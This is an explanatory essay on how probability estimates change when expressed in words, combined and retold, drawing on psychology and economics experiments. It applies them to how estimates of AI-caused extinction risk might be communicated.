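Even when "30%" is copied exactly, whether it seems high or low depends on the context. In *The Interpretation of "Likely" Depends on the Context, but "70%" Is 70%-Right?*, Windschitl and Weber (1999) gave people experts' numeric forecasts and asked them to rate how certain the event felt, using scales without numbers. In one scenario, a doctor tells a woman with a blood condition that she has a 30% chance of developing a disease related to malaria on her next trip. People who read that she was going to India felt more certain that she would fall ill than people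 who read that she was going to Hawaii. The doctor's estimate already took the destination into account, but most people associate malaria more with India than with Hawaii.

A probability can seem higher when the number it is compared with is lower. Windschitl, Martin and Flugstad (2002), in *Context and the Interpretation of Likelihood Information*, told people how common various fictitious diseases were among women and among men. If 12% of women had a disease, women seemed more vulnerable to it when the rate for men was 4% than when it was 20%.

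The reasons given with an estimate can matter more than the estimate. Flugstad and Windschitl (2003), in *The Influence of Reasons on Interpretations of Probability Forecasts*, asked 126 students to imagine needing surgery. A doctor listed five factors, either four good and one bad or the reverse, and then said that "given all these factors" the chance of failure was 10% or 20%. The students rated their optimism from 1 to 9.

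| | 10% chance of failure | 20% chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly good factors | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| Mostly bad factors | 5.9 | 5.5 |

Changing the factors moved optimism by more than a point, while doubling the risk moved it by about half a point. Students facing a 20% risk with mostly good factors were more optimistic than those facing a 10% risk with mostly bad factors, though that difference could be due to chance.

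Context seems to affect how people interpret small percentages more than large ones. Bilgin and Brenner (2013), in *Context affects the interpretation of low but not high numerical probabilities*, argue that this is because people almost always take a high number as a sign that the event will happen, whereas a low one can suggest either that it might happen or that it probably won't. Their five experiments supported this explanation.

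These experiments measured feelings, and Flugstad and Windschitl assumed that most participants still accepted the doctor's percentage as the best estimate. Context is therefore unlikely to change a number that someone copies, but it could well affect the word someone chooses to replace it, because a person who finds 10% alarming has little reason to write "unlikely".

Numbers can also make a speaker look more expert, because they suggest measurement or calculation. The evidence for this is mixed. Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2018), in *When unlikely outcomes occur*, consistently found that when an improbable event took place, forecasters who had given numbers lost less credibility than those who had used words. But Collins and Mandel point out that people found both kinds of forecaster about equally credible before they knew the outcome. Budescu and Wallsten have also argued that a forecast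 should be only as precise as the evidence allows, and a speaker who gives an exact figure for something nobody can calculate may seem less believable.

A speaker's voice and face also convey confidence, but a written quotation omits these cues. Spapens, Vromans and colleagues (2025), in *Raising Eyebrows and Raising Pitch*, played 100 young adults recordings of a man using 28 probability phrases. When his pitch rose at the end, as in a question, listeners rated him about 1.5 points less certain on a seven-point scale, and the numbers they gave for the phrases varied more. A "thinking" face with a furrowed brow had similar effects.

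### Two sentences about extinction

A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction could say "there is a 5% chance of human extinction from AI" or "AI could cause human extinction". None of the experiments above tested such sentences, and most were about health, weather, climate, money or household products, so what follows is inference.

The extremity effect may explain why speakers put "could" and "extinction" together. The harms AI might do range from minor accidents to extinction. A speaker may mention extinction because it is the most extreme, as people do with the longest-lasting battery, without thinking it probable. But a reader who hasn't considered the whole range may treat "could" as an ordinary estimate. In Kucharski's quiz, the average reading of "could happen" was about 40%, eight times the researcher's number.

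Severity might raise that reading further, since no outcome is worse than extinction. The base rate should lower it, because AI has never caused an extinction, and so should any suspicion that the speaker is exaggerating. Nobody has measured which influence is stronger for an event this extreme. Politeness probably matters less than in a doctor's office, because the sentence isn't a judgment of the listener. It could still matter if the speaker works for an AI company and the audience thinks that employees play down bad news, in which case some listeners might hear "could" as "probably will". They would be less likely to hear "5%" that way, though they could still suspect that the true figure is higher.

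The 5% has weaknesses too. Because it is low, context is especially likely to affect how large it seems. It would probably seem large beside a 0.1% estimate for another disaster and small beside a colleague's 30%. It would also seem larger after a list of ways AI might escape human control than after a list of safeguards, even if the researcher had already accounted for both.

Directionality matters most when someone else retells the estimate. "AI could cause human extinction" points towards the event. "A 5% chance" also points towards it for most readers, because people tend to give reasons why a bad outcome would happen even when its probability is low. "AI is unlikely to cause human extinction" is an equally fair description of 5%, but it points away from the event and sounds like advice not to worry. The average quiz-taker put "unlikely" at 19%, almost four times the researcher's estimate,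 so someone who reads "unlikely" could come away with a higher estimate than the researcher's and still be less worried about extinction.

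## How far can an estimate move when it is put into words and read back as a number?

How far an estimate moves depends on which word the speaker chooses for the number and what number the reader takes that word to mean. It can move again each time somebody else repeats the conversion.

### Why speakers use words at all

People tend to prefer giving probabilities in words but receiving them as numbers, which Erev and Cohen called the "preference paradox" in 1990. They asked four basketball experts to predict events such as which team would win. Three used words for almost every prediction, and the fourth almost always used numbers. The 21 amateurs in the study used words about two-thirds of the time.

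*Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?* (Juanchich and Sirota, 2020) finds the evidence for that preference less clear than its reputation suggests. In a 1993 survey, 70% of people preferred to receive numbers, but only 45% said they usually preferred to give words. In another study, 35% of patients wanted words from their doctors and 32% wanted numbers. Many experiments made people choose between a vague word and an exact percentage, but when Du and colleagues (2013) let people choose between "possible" and a range such as "30%–40%", most chose the range. Some speakers may therefore avoid percentages because they don't want to sound too exact.

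Juanchich and Sirota then interviewed people and let them answer however they liked. Participants used words for 83% of their answers about facts they didn't know, such as whether Reynes is a village in France, but for only 36% of their answers about dice and cards. Nobody can calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe as they would the odds of a die roll, so people probably tend to put it into words too.

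Their last experiment comes closest to retelling. Each question came with a pie chart that showed the chance as exactly 25% or 50%, and nearly everyone could name the percentage. Having a precise number made participants use words less often, but they still put 42% of their answers entirely into words.

Some professional forecasters use words even more. Lenhardt and colleagues (2020), in *How Likely is That Chance of Thunderstorms?*, examined 8,900 tweets from local offices of the US National Weather Service and found that forecasters mostly used words and rarely numbers. In a conference poster on the same data, Cross, Lenhardt and Ripberger reported that only 0.08% of the tweets, or about seven, combined the two. Forecasters used bare words 48 times as often as phrases that suggest a level, such as "low threat". They most often chose "possible", and readers differ especially widely in how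 they interpret that word.

### The "fair chance" at the Bay of Pigs

Before Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961, President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to evaluate the CIA's plan to overthrow Fidel Castro. On 3 February they wrote that it had "a fair chance of ultimate success". Brigadier General David Gray, who drafted the report, later told the historian Peter Wyden that the Chiefs had put the odds at about three in ten (Friedman, 2019, *War and Chance*). Gray meant the phrase as a warning, using "fair" as a teacher might to describe C-grade work.

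Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, recalled reading it that way. David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, thought the plan should have accomplished the mission. Supporters of the invasion quoted the phrase in their briefings, and Kennedy came to believe the Chiefs had endorsed the plan.

Modern readers would also be unlikely to take "a fair chance" to mean 30%. Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022), in *Combining verbal forecasts*, asked people in Britain and Ireland what probability "a chance" conveys, and the average answer was 42%. In another experiment, participants ranked "a fair chance" higher than "a chance".

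Kennedy had other reasons for optimism. The *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara* (1961), reprinted in the official series Foreign Relations of the United States, contains several predictions that parts of the assault "should be successful". It also applies "fair chance" to two different events. In an annex, the phrase refers to one objective, which was to hold a beachhead long enough to establish a provisional government and inspire uprisings, but in the conclusions it refers to the whole plan.

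The three-in-ten figure has weaknesses too. The memorandum contains no number, and Gray supplied this one about fifteen years after the invasion failed, when he was still troubled that he hadn't insisted on figures. The Chiefs were also evaluating an earlier plan, for a landing near the city of Trinidad. The number has since changed in retelling. *Vague verbiage in forecasting*, which summarizes the story as Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner tell it in *Superforecasting*, puts it at 25%.

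### One round trip

A little arithmetic shows how much movement to expect. Let E(w|p) be the chance that a speaker who has the number p in mind picks the word w, and let D(q|w) be the chance that a reader takes the number q from that word. The chance that p becomes q after one round trip is

K(q|p) = Σ E(w|p) × D(q|w)

where Σ means adding up the results for every available word. The formula assumes that the reader sees only the word.

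The example below is an illustration with three words and three invented kinds of reader, not a measurement of real conversations. Each reader turns a word into a number based on the answers to Kucharski's quiz. Middle readers use the average answer for that word. Low readers use the bottom of the range containing the middle 80% of answers, and high readers use the top.

| Word | Low reader | Middle reader | High reader |
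|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 5% | 19% | 30% |
| Could happen | 15% | 40% | 60% |
| Likely | 60% | 73% | 85% |

If each kind makes up a third of the population, the spread of readings for "could happen" and "likely" is about the same as in the quiz. I also assume that speakers choose the word they would read as closest to their number.

Suppose first that everyone is a middle reader. A speaker with 5% in mind says "unlikely", and the listener takes it to mean 19%. The next speaker to put that 19% into words will also choose "unlikely", and the next listener will also take it to mean 19%, so the estimate moves by 14 points once and then stays the same. An estimate of 10% also becomes 19%, so a listener can't tell whether the first speaker had 5% or 10% in mind. If the first speaker had instead said that the event "could happen", the 5% would have become 40% and stayed there.

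An estimate stays stable through retelling only if people read a word as the same number and would choose that word for that number. Otherwise, someone who reads a word as 19% might pass it on as "could happen", and the estimate would move again.

### What shared readings would cost

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, estimated how much accuracy is lost when a number is put into words and read back once. They used 888,328 percentage forecasts that 1,832 volunteers had made on 380 questions in world politics, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. They divided the 0–100% scale into ranges and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its range, as if every forecaster had used a word for the range and every reader had taken that word to mean the midpoint.

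They compared the two versions using the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower scores are better. A 60% forecast scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event happens (counted as 1) and 0.6² = 0.36 if it doesn't (counted as 0). The table shows how much the score worsened on the median question. "Superforecasters" were the top 2% of participants each year.

| Ranges used | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
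|---|---|---|
| Seven, from the official US intelligence list of 2015 | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Seven of equal width | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Three, like low, medium and high confidence | 7.3% | 54.7% |
| Two, like writing "we assess" or not | 22.1% | 141.7% |

Converting forecasts to seven words with agreed meanings made most forecasters only slightly less accurate. The best forecasters lost more accuracy because they could make finer distinctions than the words' ranges allowed. Their error scores were also close to zero before the conversion, so even a small change was a large percentage of the score.

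These results may understate the risk of using words instead of numbers for rare disasters. If an event doesn't happen, a 1% forecast scores 0.0001 and a 7% forecast scores 0.0049, a tiny difference on a scale that runs to 1. But a 7% chance of disaster could justify spending seven times as much on prevention as a 1% chance. The volunteers also made their forecasts an average of only 76 days before the questions closed, whereas estimates of AI catastrophe often cover decades.

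### When readers differ

Now suppose the population in the three-word example contains all three kinds of people. Everyone would call a 5% chance "unlikely", but a third of listeners would take that to mean 5%, a third 19% and a third 30%. The average of their interpretations is 18%. Since nobody interprets the word as less than 5%, the average error and the bias are both 13 points.

An estimate of 10% is slightly more complicated. Middle and high readers would call it "unlikely". For low readers it is exactly halfway between "unlikely" and "could happen", so assume that half of them choose each. Then E(unlikely|10%) is 5/6 and E(could happen|10%) is 1/6. The chance that a listener ends up with 19% is

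K(19%|10%) = 5/6 × 1/3 + 1/6 × 0 + 0 × 0 = 5/18 ≈ 28%

The same calculation gives a 6% chance that the listener ends up with 60%. Across all listeners, the average is 21%, with an error of 14 points and a bias of 11. One estimate started at twice the other, but after one round trip their averages are only three points apart.

The estimate can keep moving if people convert it again. The table shows the average number after repeated round trips from number to words and back, with a new, randomly chosen person making each conversion.

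| Round trips | Starting from 5% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 21% | 73% |
| 2 | 25% | 28% | 69% |
| 3 | 31% | 33% | 66% |
| 5 | 40% | 41% | 62% |
| 10 | 50% | 51% | 57% |
| Very many | 55% | 55% | 55% |

An estimate of 5% can become "likely" even if everyone in the chain behaves reasonably. A high reader takes "unlikely" to mean 30%, which a middle reader would describe as "could happen". Another high reader takes that to mean 60%, which another middle reader would call "likely". Individual chains also spread much further apart than you would expect from the averages. After one round trip from 5%, every listener has a number between 5% and 30%. After three, the numbers range from 5% to 85%, and after ten, the latest word is "likely" in half of the chains.

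Retelling is what mathematicians call a Markov chain if each person sees only the latest message and the mix of people stays the same. In the long run, the starting number then makes no difference, provided that some series of conversions can lead from any word to any other and that a word is sometimes converted to a number and back to the same word. Without that last condition, the chain could cycle through the words forever. The starting number did matter when everyone was a middle reader, because "unlikely" could never lead to "likely", so listeners could always tell whether the original estimate had been low or high.

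The final 55% depends on the assumptions and is not a prediction. High readers switch from "could happen" to "likely" at 72.5%, so 73% barely counts as "likely". If they called 73% "could happen" instead, the long-run average would be 47%. The speakers also have no phrase for very small chances, and adding "highly unlikely" would keep many low estimates from rising so quickly.

Real people may also retell estimates in ways that prevent this drift. Someone who copies the number stops the drift at that step, and someone who looks up the original undoes it. The drift also stops if each person hears a word and chooses which word to pass on, as long as they use words consistently. Someone who takes "unlikely" to mean 5% will say "unlikely" again when they repeat the estimate. The word then stays the same however many people repeat it, and the final number depends only on how the last listener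 interprets it. The risk of drift is therefore greatest when people keep switching between words and numbers, and a new person makes each switch.

### Speaking another person's vocabulary

Speakers could reduce the error by choosing words according to how their listeners will read them. *Lossy encoding of distributions in judgment under uncertainty* (Quillien, Bramley and Lucas, 2025) describes a guess as a short statement into which a speaker compresses a set of beliefs. A good guess lets the listener rebuild those beliefs as closely as possible. The paper's four experiments supported this theory, but they weren't about probability words.

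The theory also suggests that "could" may mislead because listeners expect the outcomes a speaker mentions to be more probable than the ones left out. Suppose someone gives Germany a 45% chance of winning the World Cup, France 40%, Brazil 10% and Italy 5%. "Germany or Italy will win" is more likely to be true than "Germany will win", but it sounds like a worse guess because it implies that Italy has a better chance than France. For the same reason, listeners may overestimate the chance of an extreme outcome when a speaker says it "could" happen.

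Quillien and colleagues also assume that the speaker knows what the listener will infer, and they acknowledge that this is an idealization. Doctors and auditors, for example, underestimated how differently their colleagues read probability words.

A listener who knows how the speaker uses probability words can instead translate them into their own. In the three-word example, a low reader's "likely" and a high reader's "could happen" both mean 60%, so a high reader who hears "likely" from a low reader can treat it as "could happen". Karelitz and Budescu (2004) studied this translation between two people's vocabularies.

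Translating between two people's probability words requires knowing how each of them reads the words, and someone reading a news article cannot know what its author means by "likely". If a speaker uses the same word for 5% and 10%, translation also cannot recover which one they meant.

### Two forecasts of the same event

Mislavsky and Gaertig (2022), in *Combining Probability Forecasts*, found that people combine forecasts differently when they are given in words rather than numbers. When two advisers both give an event a 60% chance, people usually average the forecasts and conclude that the chance is 60%. When both advisers say the event is "likely", people are more inclined to conclude that it is "very likely", as if the second forecast added to the first. This difference appeared across eight studies with 7,334 participants, for both hypothetical and real events.

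When two advisers give the same verbal forecast, most people don't choose a higher estimate than the advisers did. Chicago Booth's *More People Will Buy Insurance If You Reframe the Odds* describes a study in which two financial advisers called a rise in a stock's price "rather likely", which stood for 7 on a ten-point scale. Just over 29% of participants who saw the verbal forecasts chose 8, 9 or 10, compared with slightly more than 10% of those who saw numeric forecasts.

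Mislavsky and Gaertig thought that two forecasts below 50% would lower people's estimates and two above 50% would raise them. They had tested only forms of "likely" and "unlikely", which differ both in probability and in directionality (whether a phrase draws attention to the event happening or not happening). To separate these effects, Teigen and colleagues used "a chance", which draws attention to the event happening although people read it as 42% on average, and "not completely certain", which draws attention to it not happening although people read it as 52%.

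Participants rated how likely a stock was to rise, first after one analyst's forecast and again after a second analyst repeated it. Hearing "a chance" twice raised the average rating by 0.9 points on a ten-point scale, while hearing "not completely certain" twice lowered it by 0.5. Whether the phrase pointed toward or away from a rise therefore mattered more than the probability it conveyed. Repeating "30–40%" also raised the rating, by about 0.6 points, so using numbers doesn't fully prevent repetition from shifting estimates.

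The pattern also appeared when the analysts disagreed. People read "a chance" as 41% and "rather likely" as 60% when each phrase appeared alone. When they heard one phrase from each analyst, they put the probability at 54%, slightly above the midpoint. They read "rather unlikely" as 30% and "not quite certain" as 50%, but put the probability at only 33% when they heard both.

An estimate more extreme than both forecasts can be correct. If you start with even odds, and two advisers who also started there each reach 60% from separate evidence, each adviser's evidence multiplies the odds by 1.5. Together they make the odds 2.25 to 1, or about 69%. If both advisers relied on the same evidence, it should be counted only once, and the answer is 60%.

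Strueder and Windschitl (2024), in *Combining Forecasts From Advisors*, tested whether people distinguish between advisors with separate evidence and advisors with the same evidence. Participants estimated a tennis pair's chances after hearing from two scouts, who had either each watched a different player or both watched both players. Participants gave more extreme estimates when the scouts had separate evidence, as they should, whether the scouts used words or numbers. Overall, though, words led to more extreme estimates than numbers.

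When many articles repeat one person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, the later articles add no new evidence, so they shouldn't change the view of a reader who has seen the first. But these experiments suggest that some readers will become more convinced if each article says that AI "could" cause a catastrophe. The effect would probably be weaker if the articles gave the number, particularly if they made clear that it came from the same person.

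### Calculating with words

Some conclusions require multiplication instead of averaging. An argument that AI will cause a catastrophe may depend on several steps, and the chance that all of them happen is the product of their separate chances, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose there are four steps and each one is "likely". For the three kinds of reader in the example, the combined chance is:

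- low reader: 0.60⁴ ≈ 13%
- middle reader: 0.73⁴ ≈ 28%
- high reader: 0.85⁴ ≈ 52%

The low and high readers are 25 points apart on each step but 39 points apart on the conclusion. The middle reader would call the conclusion "unlikely", even though every step was "likely".

This assumes that people multiply correctly, which is harder with words. Mandel, Dhami and colleagues (2021), in *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers*, asked people to average and multiply sets of four probabilities. Across four experiments with 783 participants in total, those given exact numbers were more accurate and consistent than those given words. This was partly because people given exact numbers were more likely to calculate, while others more often guessed. The advantage held for both intelligence analysts and non-experts, and calculator use didn't explain it.

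In the fourth experiment, some participants received numeric ranges, such as 0.70 to 0.80, and did no better than those who received words. People who have to calculate with an uncertain estimate need a single best number as well as a range, though the range may be the most honest way to state the estimate.

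## What have experiments found when people retell forecasts?

The round trips in the previous section were calculations, but two groups of researchers have tested what people do when they retell forecasts. Salmen, Dhami and Fiedler followed probabilities along chains of four people. Three economists studied only a single retelling, but with thousands of participants, and they measured separately how well a forecast's claim and the signs of its reliability survived.

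### Four people in a chain

Salmen and colleagues presented their experiment on a conference poster in 2021. They took 24 uncertain statements about politics, the environment, public health and the economy from documents by international, EU and UK institutions. Each statement started with a probability of 25% or 75%, in one of six formats. The table shows the 75% versions of one statement, a forecast about a Russian anti-satellite system.

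| Format | Wording |
|---|---|
| Word | "likely" |
| Number | "a 75% chance" |
| Range | "a 70-80% chance" |
| Word and number | "likely (75% chance)" |
| Word and range | "likely (70-80% chance)" |
| Number and range | "a 75% (70-80%) chance" |

The 204 English-speaking participants each had one of the four positions in a retelling chain and received 12 messages.

People were most likely to change messages that used words (odds ratios of 2.36 to 2.77) and least likely to change purely numeric ones (0.32 to 0.51). An odds ratio of 2 means that the odds of a change are twice as high as in the comparison group. We can't tell from these ratios alone how often people changed messages, because that also depends on the rate in the comparison group. If people changed half of the comparison messages, they would have changed 70–73% of the messages with words and 24–34% of the numeric ones. If they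 changed a tenth of the comparison messages, the figures would be 21–24% and 3–5%.

Counting changes may also slightly overstate how much verbal forecasts are distorted. Someone who retells "likely" as "probable" has changed the message, but most readers would take nearly the same number from it. Salmen and colleagues therefore also measured the error in people's best estimates. For messages that gave the probability only in words, the error grew by about 2.6 with each position in the chain (plausible range 0.8 to 4.4). If the unit is percentage points, as the type of analysis suggests, that adds nearly eight points between the first person and the fourth.

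Distortion did not grow along the chain for the other five formats. Even "likely (75% chance)" became no more distorted after the first retelling. This suggests that including a number matters more than avoiding words, presumably because people can copy the number.

### Why did 25% rise?

Low probabilities changed more than high ones. Estimates that started at 25% rose by about 16 points, to roughly 41%. Those that started at 75% fell by about 4 points, to roughly 71%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

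The two shifts match a pull of about 10 points towards 50% plus a general upward push of about 6 points, since 10 + 6 = 16 and −10 + 6 = −4. A pull towards 50% alone would have made the shifts equal and opposite.

The way people usually interpret probability words doesn't explain the upward shift. In Kucharski's quiz, people took "unlikely" to mean 19% on average. If the 25% messages used that word, readers who interpreted it that way would have lowered the estimate slightly. Some people may have left out the phrase about probability and retold the event as if they expected it to happen. This is a guess, but people often left out such phrases in the economists' experiment.

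Many researchers explain changes in retold messages by what people already believe. Moussaïd and colleagues (2015), for example, found that participants changed messages about risk to fit their own expectations. But the available vocabulary can also change a message in ways that people don't expect. Salmen's doctoral thesis, *Communication as a Meta-Theory for Judgment and Decision-Making* (2023), describes chains in which people retold descriptions of meals. At the start, the meals' healthiness and tastiness were uncorrelated. By the end, people saw healthier meals as much tastier (a correlation of .70), even though a common stereotype holds that unhealthy food tastes better. Salmen attributes this to the many words, such as "fresh", that suggest both qualities.

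### Did numbers lead to better decisions?

Participants in the forecast experiment were also more likely to choose to act when messages used numbers instead of words, with odds 1.71 to 2.00 times as high. If half of the people who read words chose to act, 63–67% of those who read numbers would do so.

Salmen and colleagues describe the numeric messages as more persuasive. Whether that is good depends on the decision, since a 25% chance doesn't justify every precaution. Numbers would help most if they made people act more often at 75% and less often at 25%. If they made people act more often at both, some people could overreact to the low probability.

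All of these results come from a poster, which has little room for detail. The thesis does not include the forecast experiment, and no full paper seems to have followed. The chains were short, and neither starting value was near the 1–10% that is common in debates about AI catastrophe. A 5% estimate has more room to rise than a 25% one, but people might also round it down to "almost certainly not" and forget it, so it would not necessarily rise by the same 16 points.

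### House prices and sales, retold aloud

*The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2025) reports a series of experiments with more than 5,000 participants. One of its motivating examples is the "4% rule", standard advice on how much retirees can safely spend each year. The rule began as a finding in a 1994 paper, whose author warned that the data were unrepresentative and that extrapolating from them was dangerous. He was later surprised at how quickly people dropped his caveats and turned the finding into a rule.

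In the main experiment, 540 Americans listened to two recorded forecasts, each lasting a minute or slightly more. One was about house prices in a US city and the other about a US retailer's revenue. The recordings didn't name the city (New York) or the retailer (Walmart), so participants couldn't look up the answers or rely on what they already believed. Participants then recorded a voice message about each forecast. One in ten could win a $20 bonus, and they were more likely to win it if their message changed listeners' beliefs by about as much as the original did. Another 1,510 Americans listened to either the originals or the retellings.

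The economists varied whether the claim was that growth would increase or decrease, and independently varied the claim's reliability. To vary reliability, they had some participants listen to either a fluent speaker who cited respectable sources and relevant credentials, or a hesitant one who cited poor sources and admitted to having no credentials. Others heard texts that differed only in phrases such as "definitely" or "possibly", and "I am highly confident" or "I am not at all confident". Both methods gave very similar results.

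Two human coders and the AI model GPT-4 judged that 87–95% of the retellings included the claim. Only 30–45% included anything about reliability, although the coders counted even a single "might" as a mention of reliability.

Participants usually left out reliability even when they spoke at length, so a lack of time doesn't explain the omission. Their retellings averaged 114 words, about half the length of the originals. Among those of 200 to 300 words, only 20% contained a statement about reliability that all three coders recognized. People who spoke for longer mostly added more of the forecaster's arguments, such as the falling number of building permits.

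### How much of the message survived

A retelling can leave out many words and still give the right impression, so Graeber and colleagues also measured what listeners believed. They asked what the original speaker had predicted, and how likely that speaker's forecasts were to be roughly correct. They then compared how strongly the answers depended on which version of the original a listener had heard, either directly or through a retelling:

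loss = (gap after originals − gap after retellings) / gap after originals

For the claim, the gap is the difference in average belief between people whose original predicted an increase and people whose original predicted a decrease. It was 1.37 standard deviations after the originals and 0.88 after the retellings. For reliability, the gap between strong and weak versions fell from 1.18 to 0.12. Graeber and colleagues put the losses at 34% for the claim and 91% for reliability. (The rounded gaps give 36% and 90%.)

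The losses came from a compression towards the middle. Retelling made reliable forecasts seem less reliable and unreliable ones seem more reliable, by similar amounts, so the average didn't change. Listeners knew when they were hearing a retelling, but they didn't trust retold forecasts less on average. In a simple version of the model that Graeber and colleagues use to explain this, a listener's belief is a mixture of the original message and what the listener would have assumed anyway:

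belief after retelling = (1 − loss) × belief after original + loss × default

With a loss of 91%, a listener's belief about reliability comes almost entirely from their default assumption. Graeber and colleagues tested only one retelling, but if a second caused the same proportional losses, about 44% of the difference between the two claims would remain, and less than 1% of the difference in reliability.

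The loss affected listeners' own forecasts. After hearing the original messages, people changed their forecasts about twice as much in response to a reliable message as to an unreliable one, but after hearing retellings, they changed them by about the same amount for both. Retelling roughly halved the effect of reliable messages. It left the effect of unreliable messages about the same, because listeners heard a weaker version of the claim but also missed the reasons to doubt it.

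Retellings that left out reliability completely explained only 30–50% of the difference between the two losses. The rest came from retellings that kept some signs of reliability but dropped many others. For example, someone who replaces a hesitant speaker's repeated warnings with one "maybe" conveys that the speaker had doubts but not how strong they were.

These percentages depend on the setting. The participants were strangers, had to pass on both forecasts, and spoke without a script. In everyday life, people can choose not to repeat a forecast they distrust, which would keep some unreliable claims from spreading. A listener who knows the original speaker's reputation may also need fewer reminders of it.

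### Adding numbers

In June 2024, Graeber and colleagues repeated the experiment with numbers in the recordings, using values from their preregistered plan, *Additional Information*. The speaker now predicted that revenue growth would rise or fall by about 8%, or that house price growth would rise or fall by about 10%. At the end, the speaker claimed to be either more than 90% confident or only 10% confident. 181 people retold the forecasts and 834 listened.

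About half of the retellings now mentioned reliability, but only about 25% repeated the confidence percentage, while about 45% repeated the number in the claim. The loss of reliability information was 89%, almost the same as before. Numbers had made the original speakers' confidence clearer, which widened the gap between reliable and unreliable originals from 30 to 44 points on a 100-point scale, so each omission lost more information. Only about 5 of those 44 points would remain after a retelling.

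The loss for the claim fell to 13%, with a standard error of nearly 16 points, so the data are compatible with no loss and with a loss as large as in the main experiment. But the gap between the loss for the claim and the loss for its reliability is much too large to be due to chance.

The experiment also made the claim fairly easy to preserve. A listener who hears only that revenue "will fall a lot" can tell that the forecaster predicted −8% rather than +8%. The low loss therefore doesn't show that people would preserve the difference between 5% and 10%. More than half of the retellings omitted the claim's number.

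### Remembered but not mentioned

Graeber and colleagues found little sign that people leave out reliability because they think it unimportant. Participants estimated how much each kind of information would improve their chance of the bonus, and gave an average of 71% for the claim and 68% for reliability. Even those who had left reliability out rated the two similarly.

In another version, 501 people could earn the bonus only if judges thought they had conveyed the original well. For half of them, the judges would rate the claim and its reliability separately. The loss of reliability information fell only to 70%.

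Reliability doesn't seem harder to explain either. When 97 people could choose which of the two would determine their bonus, 62% chose reliability, and nearly everyone then conveyed the one they chose.

After recording their messages, participants answered questions about how reliable the original speakers were. Their answers distinguished the strong and weak versions as clearly as the answers of people who had just heard the originals did. Graeber and colleagues conclude that participants still remembered the information about reliability but didn't think of it while speaking.

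The researchers tested this by adding a reminder for 244 new participants. Before each recording, participants had to tick both "level" (the claim) and "reliability" as things they needed to convey. While recording, they saw a reminder in large red text that their bonus depended equally on both. The table compares the four versions.

| Version | Retellings that mention reliability | Loss for the claim | Loss for reliability |
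|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 30–45% | 34% | 91% |
| With numbers | about 50% | 13% | 89% |
| Bonus for conveying the content | 30–40% | 34% | 70% |
| Bonus for both, with reminder | nearly 80% | 53% | 39% |

The reminder reversed the gap, so that listeners lost more information about the claim than about its reliability. Among people who earned the same bonus without a reminder, the losses were 40% for the claim and 65% for reliability. The reminder reduced the loss for reliability by 26 points but also increased the loss for the claim by about 13, possibly because people who talked more about reliability said less about the forecast. The reminder worked best for weak forecasts, which listeners no longer took to be more reliable than they were.

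In the first version of *Lost in Transmission* (2024), Graeber, Noy and Roth suggested that people have less practice at describing how reliable a forecast is. In the 2025 version, they used records of real speech to develop this into two explanations.

People rarely ask how reliable information is. Graeber and colleagues had an AI model classify about 800,000 lines of everyday British conversation. Of the 70,974 questions it found, only 102 explicitly asked how certain or reliable the answer was. Of the 19,863 questions about second-hand information, such as the news or the weather forecast, two did. About a quarter of all questions hinted at this indirectly, for example by expressing doubt. Answers to those questions included a sign of reliability about 38% of the time, compared with 27% for other questions.

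That difference could arise because some topics make both speakers cautious. A comparison within the main experiment avoids this problem, because people were randomly assigned what they heard. When one of the two recordings contained phrases such as "possibly" or "definitely", people were more likely to mention reliability when retelling the other one (24%, up from 13%), even though the phrases had nothing to do with it.

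Graeber and colleagues found a similar pattern in television news. They compared a newspaper-based measure of economic uncertainty with how often CNN, Fox and MSNBC used words for uncertainty in economic coverage from 2010 to 2024. A channel's use of these words followed the newspaper measure more closely when it had used many of them the day before. The effect was small, an extra rise of 0.026 standard deviations in the use of these words for each standard deviation on the newspaper measure.

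The other explanation is that statements about reliability are easy to confuse in memory. People use the same few phrases, such as "maybe" and "I'm quite sure", for all kinds of claims, while a claim about, say, building permits is distinctive. In the British conversations, expressions of reliability were about 40% more similar to each other in meaning than claims were. This fits the explanation but doesn't show that the similarity caused anyone to leave something out.

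A revised version from February 2026 keeps the main conclusion. Graeber, Noy and Roth (2026) report that retelling loses more than twice as much information about a claim's reliability as about the claim itself. They add that retelling makes listeners' later decisions substantially less efficient.

### Is "10%" the claim or a qualifier?

Neither experiment included an estimate about AI, so how their results apply to one depends on how people understand it. Suppose a researcher says there is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction. One listener may take the claim to be "the risk is 10%". Another may take it to be "AI will kill us", with the 10% showing how much to believe it, similar to "I am only 10% confident" in the economic forecasts.

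Kreiss, Franke and Degen start from a similar distinction in *Uncertain evidence statements and guilt perception in iterative reproductions of crime stories*. They call the stated strength of the evidence against a suspect "adjunct information" and suggest that it is especially likely to change when people retell the story.

If people treat 10% as the claim, their retellings should usually preserve the rough size of the risk. Judging by the experiment with numbers, somewhat under half of spoken retellings would repeat the figure. Most would leave out who made the estimate, what it was based on and how confident that person was. People who heard the estimates second-hand would then give similar weight to an offhand guess and a careful study.

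If a researcher's 10% estimate of extinction counts as a qualifier, only about a quarter of retellings would repeat it. Most people would pass on the idea of extinction and the arguments for it, and their listeners would find it hard to tell whether the researcher had said 10% or 90%.

The compression formula gives a rough idea of the difference. The table uses the losses from the experiment with numbers, 13% for a claim and 89% for a qualifier, and assumes that anyone who hears the original accepts the stated number. It covers two defaults, 50% for a listener with no idea what to expect and 5% for one who already considers extinction improbable.

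| How people treat the number | Default | 10% becomes | 90% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the claim | 50% | 15% | 85% |
| As the claim | 5% | 9% | 79% |
| As a qualifier | 50% | 46% | 54% |
| As a qualifier | 5% | 6% | 15% |

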